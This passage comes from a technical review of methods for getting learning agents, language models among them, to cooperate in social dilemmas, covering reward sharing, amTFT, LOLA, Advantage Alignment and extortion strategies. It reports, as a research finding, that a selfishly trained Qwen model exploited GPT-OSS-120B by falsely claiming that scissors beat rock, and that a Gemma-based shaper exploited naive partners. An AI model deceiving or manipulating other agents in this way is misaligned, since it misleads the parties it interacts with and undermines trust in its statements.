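Players can also hand over part of their actual payoffs. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts under which each player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. It defines the self-interest level as the largest s at which every player prefers to cooperate. In the running example, this level is 2/3. Each player then puts half as much weight on its partner's payoff as on its own, because it receives 1/3 of its partner's payoff and keeps 2/3 of its own.

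This threshold can't be read off a payoff table in a Markov game, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training. They first train selfish agents, adding players one at a time. They then lower s in steps, training further at each one, until the total reward is statistically no worse than the best they measure at any s. The test is demanding because the agents start out selfish, and the contract has to move them out of a bad equilibrium.

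Willis and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, versions of the apple-picking and river-cleaning games in which Wang, Hughes and colleagues evolved rewards. In Commons Harvest, the average total reward rose from 295 when agents kept 33 per cent of their own rewards and shared the rest to 540 when they kept 29 per cent. In Clean Up, they had to keep as little as 25 per cent. Keeping 29 per cent is equivalent to giving every other player's reward about 0.4 times the weight of one's own, and keeping 25 per cent to about 0.5 times. After agents began sharing rewards in Clean Up, one became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and lived on its share of the others' harvest.

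The estimates depend on the learners as well as the game. Agents that had never played with others before learned to cooperate at a somewhat higher s, though more slowly. The standard for full cooperation is the best result these learners achieved, which can be below the best possible. In Commons Harvest, the seven cooperating agents together collected less than a single agent did alone, so they would have done better if six had stayed out of the way and shared the seventh's harvest.

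A third game was not a social dilemma. Agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only themselves or mushrooms that rewarded everyone, and eating either kind made more of that kind grow. The shared kind was the better choice even for a selfish agent, but agents trained in the full group from the start did not learn this. Exchanging rewards slightly lowered their performance. A low total reward may therefore come from poor learning rather than conflicting interests.

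More sharing isn't always better. In further runs on the first two games, agents trained at the self-interest level did better than agents that shared everything equally. *SocialJax* (2025), which presents a suite of test games, points out that under a common reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its own actions raised the reward and can collect its share without contributing.

### One prosocial hunter

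A player who cares about a selfish partner gets exploited in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example but can benefit in a Stag Hunt. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) examined whether changing only one agent's reward could raise that agent's own payoff in the long run.

Take again the Stag Hunt in which two stag hunters get 4 each and a lone stag hunter gets 0. With a weight w on the partner's payoff, hunting stag is better when the partner does so with probability above

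(3 + w)/(5 + 5w).

The threshold is again 0.6 for a selfish hunter and 0.4 for a prosocial one, which maximises the average of the two payoffs. With the same learning rule as before, two selfish hunters end up hunting stag from 32 per cent of starting pairs. This rises to 50 per cent if one hunter is prosocial and 68 per cent if both are. Making one hunter prosocial therefore raises the expected final payoff of both hunters from 3.32 to 3.5.

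Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs by policy gradient on a similar payoff table and also found that one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In groups of five on a star-shaped network, where one central agent plays with all the others, making only that agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted stag. A single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone played with everyone. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in a "weak-link" game, where each player chooses how much effort to make and the lowest effort determines the benefit to all.

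The results also varied in games where agents moved around a board. In one, plants were worth more to both players if neither picked them early. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game because the agents sometimes discovered the benefit of waiting through random play. It did little in another game, where a stag chased the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent often ran into the stag while its partner was elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag.

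The partner must also still be learning. If the partner hunts stag half the time and never changes, a prosocial hunter chooses stag and averages 2, while a selfish one chooses hare and averages 2.5.

### Populations with different preferences

Most of these methods give every agent the same degree of concern for others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a mixture works better. They used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others, and expressed it as an angle:

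θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

A target of 0° means that all the reward goes to the agent itself, 45° means that the others get as much on average as the agent does, and 90° means that all of it goes to the others. Each agent's training reward was its game reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the actual and target angles. Unlike a weight on the partner's payoff, this penalty does not depend on the size of the rewards, so two agents that earn 1 each have the same angle as two that earn 10 each.

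Each population had 30 agents, and five of them, chosen at random, played in each episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, which are very similar to the two games above, and agents could also fine each other. In each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations with targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, and 80 varied populations with average targets between 15° and 75°. The table gives the average total reward and, in brackets, an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same.

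| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to pick them, so most worked for the others and a few specialised in collecting the reward. The varied populations with an average target of 75° shared more evenly in both games. They earned over three times as much as the altruists in Cleanup, but less than the altruists in HarvestPatch. Within the varied populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more pollution and more often left the last apple in a patch, which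 lets the patch grow back.

McKee and colleagues credit variety with part of this success, but their design makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of the average level of concern. They trained no uniform population at 75°. Uniform and varied populations can be compared at only one shared average, 45°, and variety made little difference there. The totals in HarvestPatch overlap widely, and those in Cleanup are all close to zero. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median rewards in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. The experiment is better evidence for strong concern for others, short of pure altruism, than for variety itself.

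### Rewarding an even division

Another way to avoid unequal specialisation is to put fairness into the reward itself. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a player's own reward x and the other's reward y as

(αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight on the player's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. With equal weights and ρ = 1, the formula gives the average, so rewards of 9 and 1 score 5, while two rewards of 4 score 4. As ρ approaches 0, the unequal split's score falls to 3 and the equal split's stays at 4, so the equal split wins. For very negative ρ, only the smaller reward counts. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to expected future rewards, since an agent that cleans now may not benefit until later. In Cleanup and Harvest, their agents earned more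 in total and shared it more equally than both ordinary learners and learners that only disliked inequality.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses logarithms, which corresponds to ρ near 0. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected reward plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected rewards. Taking 1 point from an agent that has 2 therefore matters more than taking it from an agent that has 20.

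This lowers the weight needed for cooperation, but how much depends on where the payoff scale starts. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the running example requires adding a constant to every payoff. Adding 2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.26, adding 3 lowers it to 0.32, and adding a very large constant leaves it near 0.5. By contrast, Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level does not change when the same constant is added to every payoff.

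Xu and colleagues tested the method with seven agents in Cleanup. Agents trained on the sum of logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. Agents trained on the plain sum collected about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. The plain sum directly rewards a higher total, so training must have failed to find good policies for these agents. The experiment is therefore evidence that the sum of logarithms is a better training signal, but it doesn't show that maximising the total must produce inequality. When Xu and colleagues varied α, 0.7 gave the most apples and full concern for others (α = 1) gave the fewest, much as Willis and colleagues found with reward exchange. The episodes and training were short, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples grew back too fast to create real scarcity.

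### When the partner takes advantage

A memoryless agent with w above 1/2 cooperates unconditionally, so a selfish partner can exploit it. In Coins, agents trained on summed rewards averaged −56 against a selfishly trained agent, which scored 109. Selfish partners can also exploit language models trained on summed rewards.

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an agent varies how much of its reward it gives to a partner. It estimates how much better the partner's latest move was for it than the moves it expected, and gives more when the difference is larger. It does not need to see the partner's rewards. A partner gets nothing if its move is no better than expected. This limits exploitation, but it also means that a partner gets nothing once its cooperation is fully predictable. That may be why, in Kong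 and colleagues' analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on cooperating more than half the time rather than always.

Lerer and Peysakhovich use self-play to train two policies, a defecting one with selfish rewards and a cooperative one with summed rewards, and combine them in an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner gains by defecting.

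Let Q(a) be the total reward the partner can expect if it makes move a now and both players then follow the cooperative policies. If c is the move that the partner's cooperative policy would make, the entry for an actual move a, called the debit, is

d = Q(a) − Q(c).

The agent estimates d by simulation. It plays out many copies of the game from the current position, half starting with a and half with c, and compares the partner's average rewards. A different but equally harmless route to a coin leaves the account unchanged on average. When the accumulated debit W passes a set limit, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps, then clears the account and returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that

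V(cooperate) − V(defect for k steps, then cooperate) > fW,

where V is the partner's expected reward when both players behave as described, and f is a safety factor above 1. A higher limit makes the agent less likely to punish by mistake but lets the partner get away with more.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the partner does best by cooperating whenever amTFT cooperates, provided that in every state

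V(cooperate) − V(defect for ever) > d*/γ.

Here d* is the largest possible debit, and dividing by γ accounts for the punishment starting one step later. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator gives a debit of 1, and the partner loses 1/(1 − γ) under permanent defection. The condition again becomes γ > 1/2. At γ = 0.9, one round of punishment is too short, because losing 1 in the next round counts as only 0.9 today. With two rounds the partner loses 1.71, which is enough. One round is enough under tit-for-tat because the partner must also cooperate with a defector to end the punishment, while amTFT returns to cooperation whatever the partner does.

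The proof assumes that values are exact and that, during punishment, the partner can do no better than follow its own defecting policy. It also assumes that any two cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. The battle of the sexes violates this last assumption.

### How amTFT performed

Lerer and Peysakhovich had the strategies play each other in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong. The table gives the row player's average score in Coins. The captions of the paper's full results for the two games are swapped, but its table headings and separate summary show that these figures are for Coins.

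| | Cooperator | Defector | amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A partner of amTFT earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so it has an incentive to cooperate. Two amTFT agents do nearly as well as two unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, amTFT loses much less than an unconditional cooperator does, but it still loses because it goes back to cooperating after each punishment.

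Judging moves by their value was essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a grim-trigger agent that defected permanently once its partner deviated from the move its cooperative policy predicted. It treated harmless differences as defection and scored only 2 against a copy of itself.

The evidence from Pong is weaker. A player who scores gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, so the best joint policy is to hit the ball gently back and forth. According to the paper's summary, a partner of amTFT gains 2.5 points by cooperating rather than defecting, but in the full results the partner scores −4 either way.

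Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish agent in Coins against a fixed partner. The agent learned to take every coin when the partner always cooperated or always defected, but it learned to cooperate when the partner played amTFT. Both players earned more in the amTFT case than when the partner always defected.

### Who has to agree

A developer that trains all the agents in a system can choose their rewards without anyone else's consent. When separate developers train the agents, the choice of reward can itself be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each developer trains agents without memory and must choose between a selfish reward and a prosocial one with w above 1/2. Their agents then earn the payoffs of the original game, where choosing the prosocial reward is equivalent to cooperating and choosing the selfish reward is equivalent to defecting, so a self-interested developer chooses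 the selfish reward.

A binding contract changes this. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, so that each has a reason to protect the others' catch. In the running example, both players must agree to hand over more than a third of their payoffs. One player could also act alone by promising slightly more than half of its own payoff, say 51 per cent. Its partner then gains by cooperating, while the player still defects. The player ends up with 0.98 and its partner with 0.02, which is better for both than mutual defection but very uneven. Either arrangement needs someone to measure the payoffs and enforce the transfer.

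Without a contract, a self-interested developer has reason to make its agent prosocial in a Stag Hunt if the partner is still learning. In a social dilemma, the developer needs an agent that can withdraw cooperation. Based on the scores in the Coins game, an agent using amTFT scores higher on average than a defector if more than about 34 per cent of partners also use amTFT and the rest defect. This makes the developers' choice between amTFT and defection a Stag Hunt. Unconditional cooperators weaken the case for amTFT, because a defector scores 109 against them and amTFT only 69.

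## Agents that take each other's learning into account

amTFT influences its partner through a rule of punishment that its designers wrote by hand. Opponent shaping tries to get similar behaviour out of learning itself. An agent that uses it assumes that its partner is also learning, and chooses its own behaviour partly for its effect on what the partner will learn. The agent's reward stays selfish. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including one it would pay to cooperate with.

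### The extra term in LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' adjustable numbers, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner follows the gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent looks at what its return will be after the partner's next learning step:

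V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here η is the size of the partner's step. If the step is small, this return is roughly V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂. Foerster and colleagues differentiate it with respect to θ₁, treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant, and get

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is the naive gradient. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is what player 1 gains when the partner's policy changes, and the second derivative is how much player 1 can alter the partner's incentive to make that change.

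In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the extra term has no effect when players have no memory, because player 1 can't change the partner's gradient of −1. A LOLA agent therefore learns to defect, as a naive learner does.

Memory changes this. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability a after the partner has cooperated and b after the partner has defected, while the partner cooperates with a fixed probability q. Ignoring discounting, the average payoffs per round are

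V₁ = 2q − b − (a − b)q and V₂ = 2b + 2(a − b)q − q.

A naive player 1 lowers both a and b, because each only costs it something. But the partner's gradient with respect to q is 2(a − b) − 1, which rises with a and falls with b. Adding LOLA's extra term gives these gradients for player 1:

- for a: −q + 2η(2 − a + b)
- for b: −(1 − q) − 2η(2 − a + b)

If a, b and q all start at 0.5 and η is 0.25, the gradient is +0.5 for a and −1.5 for b. Player 1 starts to learn tit-for-tat, returning cooperation and answering defection with defection. If η is below 1/8, the immediate loss from cooperating outweighs the extra term, and a falls too.

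Foerster and colleagues used payoffs that were each 2 lower than those in the running example, so 2 has been added to the averages reported here. Their agents remembered the last round, and γ was 0.96. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round out of a possible 1 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent, while naive pairs averaged 0.02. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs still averaged 0.83.

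In a further experiment, Foerster and colleagues mixed the two kinds of learner. The table gives the row player's average payoff.

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | 0.72 | 0.96 |

A player does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses, so choosing between these two learning rules is not a dilemma. Going one step further did not help. An agent that expected its partner to use LOLA, and tried to shape how that partner learned, scored only 0.83 against a LOLA partner. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only rules that follow gradients, and left open whether a wider search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

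### Costs and repairs

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from the partner's moves. In Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had the true parameters, and about 60 per cent when they estimated them. LOLA also needs second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from samples. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation these require grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out language models. Finally, LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is wrong whenever both sides use LOLA.

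Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found a game where this last error hurts both players. Two riders on a tandem face in opposite directions and apply forces x and y to their pedals. Each loses (x + y)² because they work against each other, minus twice their own force because pedalling forwards is easier. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and if their forces are equal, each loses 0. LOLA riders can't stay there, because each pushes harder to make the other ease off, and neither eases off. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at a total force of 4/3, where each loses 0.44.

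Letcher and colleagues' remedy, SOS, shrinks the shaping term when it conflicts with LookAhead, a more cautious rule that anticipates the partner's step without trying to influence it. SOS also shrinks the term when the players are close to a point where neither has a gradient to follow. It provably converges to stable equilibria from nearby starting points, and in the repeated dilemma it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. LookAhead alone mostly learned to defect, so anticipating the partner's step was not enough to produce reliable cooperation in that game.

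One could also correct the mistaken assumption about the partner directly, by having each agent expect a LOLA partner, then a partner who expects a LOLA partner, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found that this can increase the mismatch between expected and actual updates. In the tandem game, six levels of this reasoning cut the mismatch from 0.08 to 0.000002 when the step size was 0.1, but raised it from 128 to 131,072 when the step size was 1. Their method, COLA, instead trains neural networks to output a pair of updates, each of which is the right step given the other, and it needs no more than second derivatives.

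COLA converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. But Willi and colleagues proved that even consistent updates can move players away from stable equilibria, so mistaken expectations do not fully explain LOLA's trouble with the tandem game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents earned close to the highest total without learning tit-for-tat.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that does not need the higher derivatives. It treats the partner's learning as a larger game in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. The action is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and the reward is what that episode yields. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find behaviour that increases reward several updates later, without full access to the partner's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues object that M-FOS gives the current episode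 too much weight relative to later ones, which obscures some of the information about shaping.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in ordinary policy gradient training. That training weights each move by its advantage, which is how much better the player can expect to do after the moves in that round than it could before them. Duque and colleagues assume that the partner chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from the move. Player 1 can then influence the partner by changing how much each of its moves is worth. After some approximation, this means replacing player 1's advantage at time t, A¹ₜ, with

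A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ.

A¹ₜ is the credit that a naive learner would use. The sum in brackets measures how much better or worse player 1 has been doing than it expected, with recent rounds counting most. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage from the present moves, and β sets the strength of the added term. Moves that help the partner get extra credit when player 1 has been doing well, but when player 1 has been doing badly the sum is negative, so moves that hurt the partner get it instead.

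In the running example with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and both players still moving at random, cooperating has an average advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and +1 for the partner. If the partner cooperated in the last round, player 1's advantage in that round was +1 on average, and its advantages in earlier rounds average 0. The credit for cooperating now is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.31. If the partner defected, player 1's average advantage in that round was −1, and the credit is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31. Training therefore makes player 1 more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates and less likely to after the partner defects. With β below about 0.62, cooperation would become less likely in both cases.

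Duque and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the policies are parameterised, LOLA's extra term also consists of products of the two players' advantages. Their own version needs the partner's advantages, and therefore information about the partner's rewards, but it doesn't need second derivatives or the partner's parameters.

They also prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. This protects good equilibria, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the term can steer a pair away from it only earlier in training, before they have fully settled there.

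In the repeated dilemma, agents trained this way behaved much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested the method in Commons Harvest, with five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters that overharvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained as an exploiter scores 1, the best of their ten agents averaged 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94.

For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies every other agent's present advantage by the same sum of past advantages. This sum doesn't include information about who caused the past gains or losses, so an agent harmed by one neighbour gets extra credit for harming all its neighbours.

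### Shaping between language models

Piche and colleagues, whose language models all became greedy under ordinary training, also applied Advantage Alignment to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They did eight training runs in each of their three games, and in half of the training matches the model played against a stored earlier version of itself. In the disguised Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperated. Against a defector, they lost the first round and then defected too.

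The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games. Where two figures appear, the first is for the player named first. The cooperators and greedy players follow fixed rules in Split No-Comm, but in Trust-and-Split they are models trained on summed and selfish rewards, respectively.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two aligned | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Two greedy | 82.5 | 27.5 |
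| Two cooperators | 127.5 | 49.9 |
| Aligned and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Aligned and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Two aligned models earn less than two cooperators, but an aligned model loses less than a cooperator does when it meets a greedy player. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy partner lowers a cooperator's score from 49.9 to 17.5 and an aligned model's from 41.6 to 26.2. The greedy partner gets only 30.0 from an aligned model, so it would do better to cooperate.

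A developer choosing between an aligned and a greedy model for Trust-and-Split faces a Stag Hunt. On these averages, the aligned model earns more if at least about 10 per cent of partners are also aligned and the rest are greedy. For amTFT in Coins, the threshold was 34 per cent. As with amTFT, the case for the aligned model is weaker if some partners cooperate unconditionally.

These averages include two failed runs out of eight in each game, which ended in greedy play. If those runs earned exactly the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, much closer to full cooperation. The failures may also explain why the aligned models seem to take advantage of cooperators in Trust-and-Split. If two of the eight behaved like the greedy model, the other six and their cooperative partners would each have earned about 43. In Split No-Comm, the same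 calculation still leaves the aligned models ahead of their partners, by about 131 to 114.

Prompting alone was less effective. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperation and defection meant in each game. This worked in the disguised dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Training against a frozen partner

A stricter test of a policy is to hold it fixed and train a selfish agent to get as much as possible out of it. Piche and colleagues did this in Trust-and-Split with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After roughly 50 training steps, the much smaller Qwen model began to exploit it, for example by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get them, and GPT-OSS-120B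 accepted this. The same kind of trick worked on GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, in a single run.

When Piche and colleagues froze their aligned models instead, the selfish learner failed to exploit them and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it more reward. This is good evidence that the aligned policy rewards cooperation. It is weaker evidence about large models in general, since the aligned models had trained on this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Both exploited models are also old by now.

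### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues also removed one component at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives the average payoff when the resulting models played each other.

| Training | Disguised dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No stored earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
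| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The last row comes from the runs mentioned earlier, in which all the models became greedy even though they trained against their past selves. With the alignment term, training against past selves was essential in one game and made little difference in the other two, so it seems mainly useful for keeping training from collapsing. Comparing games that share a random seed mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make the rewards very noisy.

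The method is still fragile. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs ended in malformed text. They also had to choose β separately for each game. If β is too low, the models become greedy, and if it is too high, the added term dominates. A model can then increase that term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

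All of these games had two players, and training used both players' advantages. The finished model doesn't need this information, but separate developers would have to share data about their agents' rewards to train this way.

### Shaping a partner for one's own benefit

Shaping need not produce a fair result. In the LOLA calculation above, the partner keeps learning to cooperate as long as a − b is above 1/2. A selfish player therefore does best by setting b to 0 and a only slightly above 0.5. The partner ends up cooperating in every round for a payoff barely above 0, while the player gets almost 1.5. LOLA's result against naive learners, 0.72 to 0.46, is a milder case of the same inequality.

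*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can set the terms of such a deal alone. An extortionate strategy keeps the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a chosen multiple of the partner's gain, whatever the partner does. The following strategy does this for the running example with a multiple of 3.

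| Last round | Extortioner cooperates with probability |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With these numbers, the extortioner's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next by a tenth of the difference between its own last payoff and three times the partner's. After mutual cooperation, for instance, it changes by (1 − 3)/10, from 1 to 0.8. Over a long game, these changes must average out to zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. The extortioner's average payoff must therefore be three times the partner's.

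If the partner always defects, both get 0. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets 0.21 and the extortioner gets 0.64. If it always cooperates, it gets 0.43 and the extortioner gets 1.29. A partner that adjusts its play only to raise its own payoff will learn to cooperate fully, even though two steady cooperators would get 1 each. Press and Dyson simulated partners that learned this way in small steps, and the extortioner reached its highest possible score every time. They did not prove that this must always happen.

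The rule becomes tit-for-tat when the multiple is 1 instead of 3 and the changes are a third instead of a tenth. Reciprocity and extortion therefore work by the same mechanism and differ in the share that the player demands.

A partner that recognizes extortion can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing helps only if the extortioner can still change its strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this reply and argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. But people do not always hold out. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies. Extortion earned more than a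 generous strategy when the games were long and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate strategies averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

Language models can also learn to shape how other agents learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS and its successors into a method called ShapeLLM and used it with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One copy, the shaper, played a naive learner in blocks of five episodes of 20 rounds each. The naive learner updated after every episode, and the shaper only after the whole block, so the shaper's training rewarded it for how its partner changed. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes.

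In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners ended up scoring 1 each per round, while the shaper scored 3.96 and left its partner with 0.10. This goes beyond extortion, which always leaves the partner some reason to cooperate. The partner would have scored ten times as much by always defecting, so it had failed to learn a good reply to the shaper. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady while its partner went on cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. It succeeded against partners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Giving a naive learner a similar summary of past play did not have this effect. The experiments used one small model and single-word moves, so they don't show whether a stronger learner, or one able to talk, could be exploited in the same way.

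The same method helped both players in a Stag Hunt. Pairs of naive learners usually settled on hunting hare and averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its partner each got 3.96. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led its partner to mutual cooperation only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for that outcome. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs did not work, because it then cooperated while its partner defected.

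A selfish shaper's behaviour also depends on whom it trains with. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents that train against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, but two M-FOS agents that train to shape each other learn to reciprocate. Piche and colleagues trained their aligned models only with copies and earlier versions of themselves, which were never as easy to exploit as ShapeLLM's naive partner.

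## Training against a mixed pool of partners

In mixed-pool training, an agent meets partners of different kinds, and nobody tells it which kind it is playing. Its reward stays selfish, and its designers write no rule of punishment. The argument that this should lead to cooperation has four steps:

1. An agent can extort a partner that keeps adapting to raise its own reward.
2. Extortion earns more than mutual defection, so an agent that meets such partners has a reason to stop defecting.
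3. When two extortioners meet, each makes cooperation the other's best reply, so training pushes both towards cooperation.
4. A pool with both kinds of partner therefore draws agents out of defection without leaving them stuck in mutual extortion.

Meulemans and colleagues put forward this argument and tested it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the running example.

### Two timescales

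In the experiments, a naive learner updates its policy after every episode, which is one short repeated game. A learning-aware agent keeps its policy fixed while its partner makes a series of updates, then makes a single update based on its total reward over the series. In the neural-network version, a series consists of 20 episodes of ten rounds each. The learning-aware agent's network can remember all the earlier episodes, so it can respond to changes in its partner's policy.

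Reinforcement learners usually average over many games before they update, because single games are too noisy. Here the naive partner played 16 games in parallel between updates, which makes it easy to misjudge a move's value. Suppose a cooperative move lowers an agent's reward by 1 now and would raise its later reward by 3 if the partner learned from that game alone. Because the partner averages over 16 games, the move changes its policy only about a sixteenth as much. But the partner then uses the changed policy in all 16 games, and the agent gains 3/16 in each, so the total gain is still 3 and the move is worth making.

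COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), the method that Meulemans and colleagues derived, takes this into account. With B parallel games, it credits each move with

(1/B) · (remaining reward in the same game and episode) + (1/B) · (reward in all B games in all later episodes).

It then sums the updates over all moves and games, because averaging them would shrink the signal as B grows. In the example, the credit is (−1 + 3)/16, which is positive. M-FOS, the earlier shaping method, averages the later rewards over the batch but leaves the current episode's reward at full size. Its credit is −1 + 3/16, or −0.81, so it discourages the move. A method that uses only the game in which the agent made the move also gives −0.81, and larger batches make the error worse.

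### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first removed sampling noise by describing each policy with five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and calculating the gradients exactly. Over 32 runs, learning-aware agents that trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even if they began as defectors. Their strategies were close to the extortionate family that Press and Dyson had described. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

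The running example shows why. Suppose an extortioner holds its payoff at three times its partner's, and let x and y be the shares of rounds in which the extortioner and the partner cooperate. Their average payoffs are 2y − x and 2x − y. Setting the first equal to three times the second gives x = 5y/7, so the extortioner cooperates five sevenths as often as its partner, whatever the partner does. Each extra cooperative move lowers the partner's payoff by 1 directly but adds 10/7 through the extortioner's response. A harsher extortioner responds with less cooperation, but the ratio x/y always stays above one half, the partner's break-even point. If two such extortioners meet, they start out defecting and earning 0, but each would gain by cooperating more, so the gradient pushes both toward more cooperation.

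This calculation also suggests that two extortioners will train each other to punish less as well as to cooperate more, because cooperating with an extortioner always increases an agent's reward, even right after the extortioner has defected. If they lose the ability to punish, defection increases reward again. Naive learners in the pool could prevent this, because they keep rewarding an agent that responds differently to cooperation and defection.

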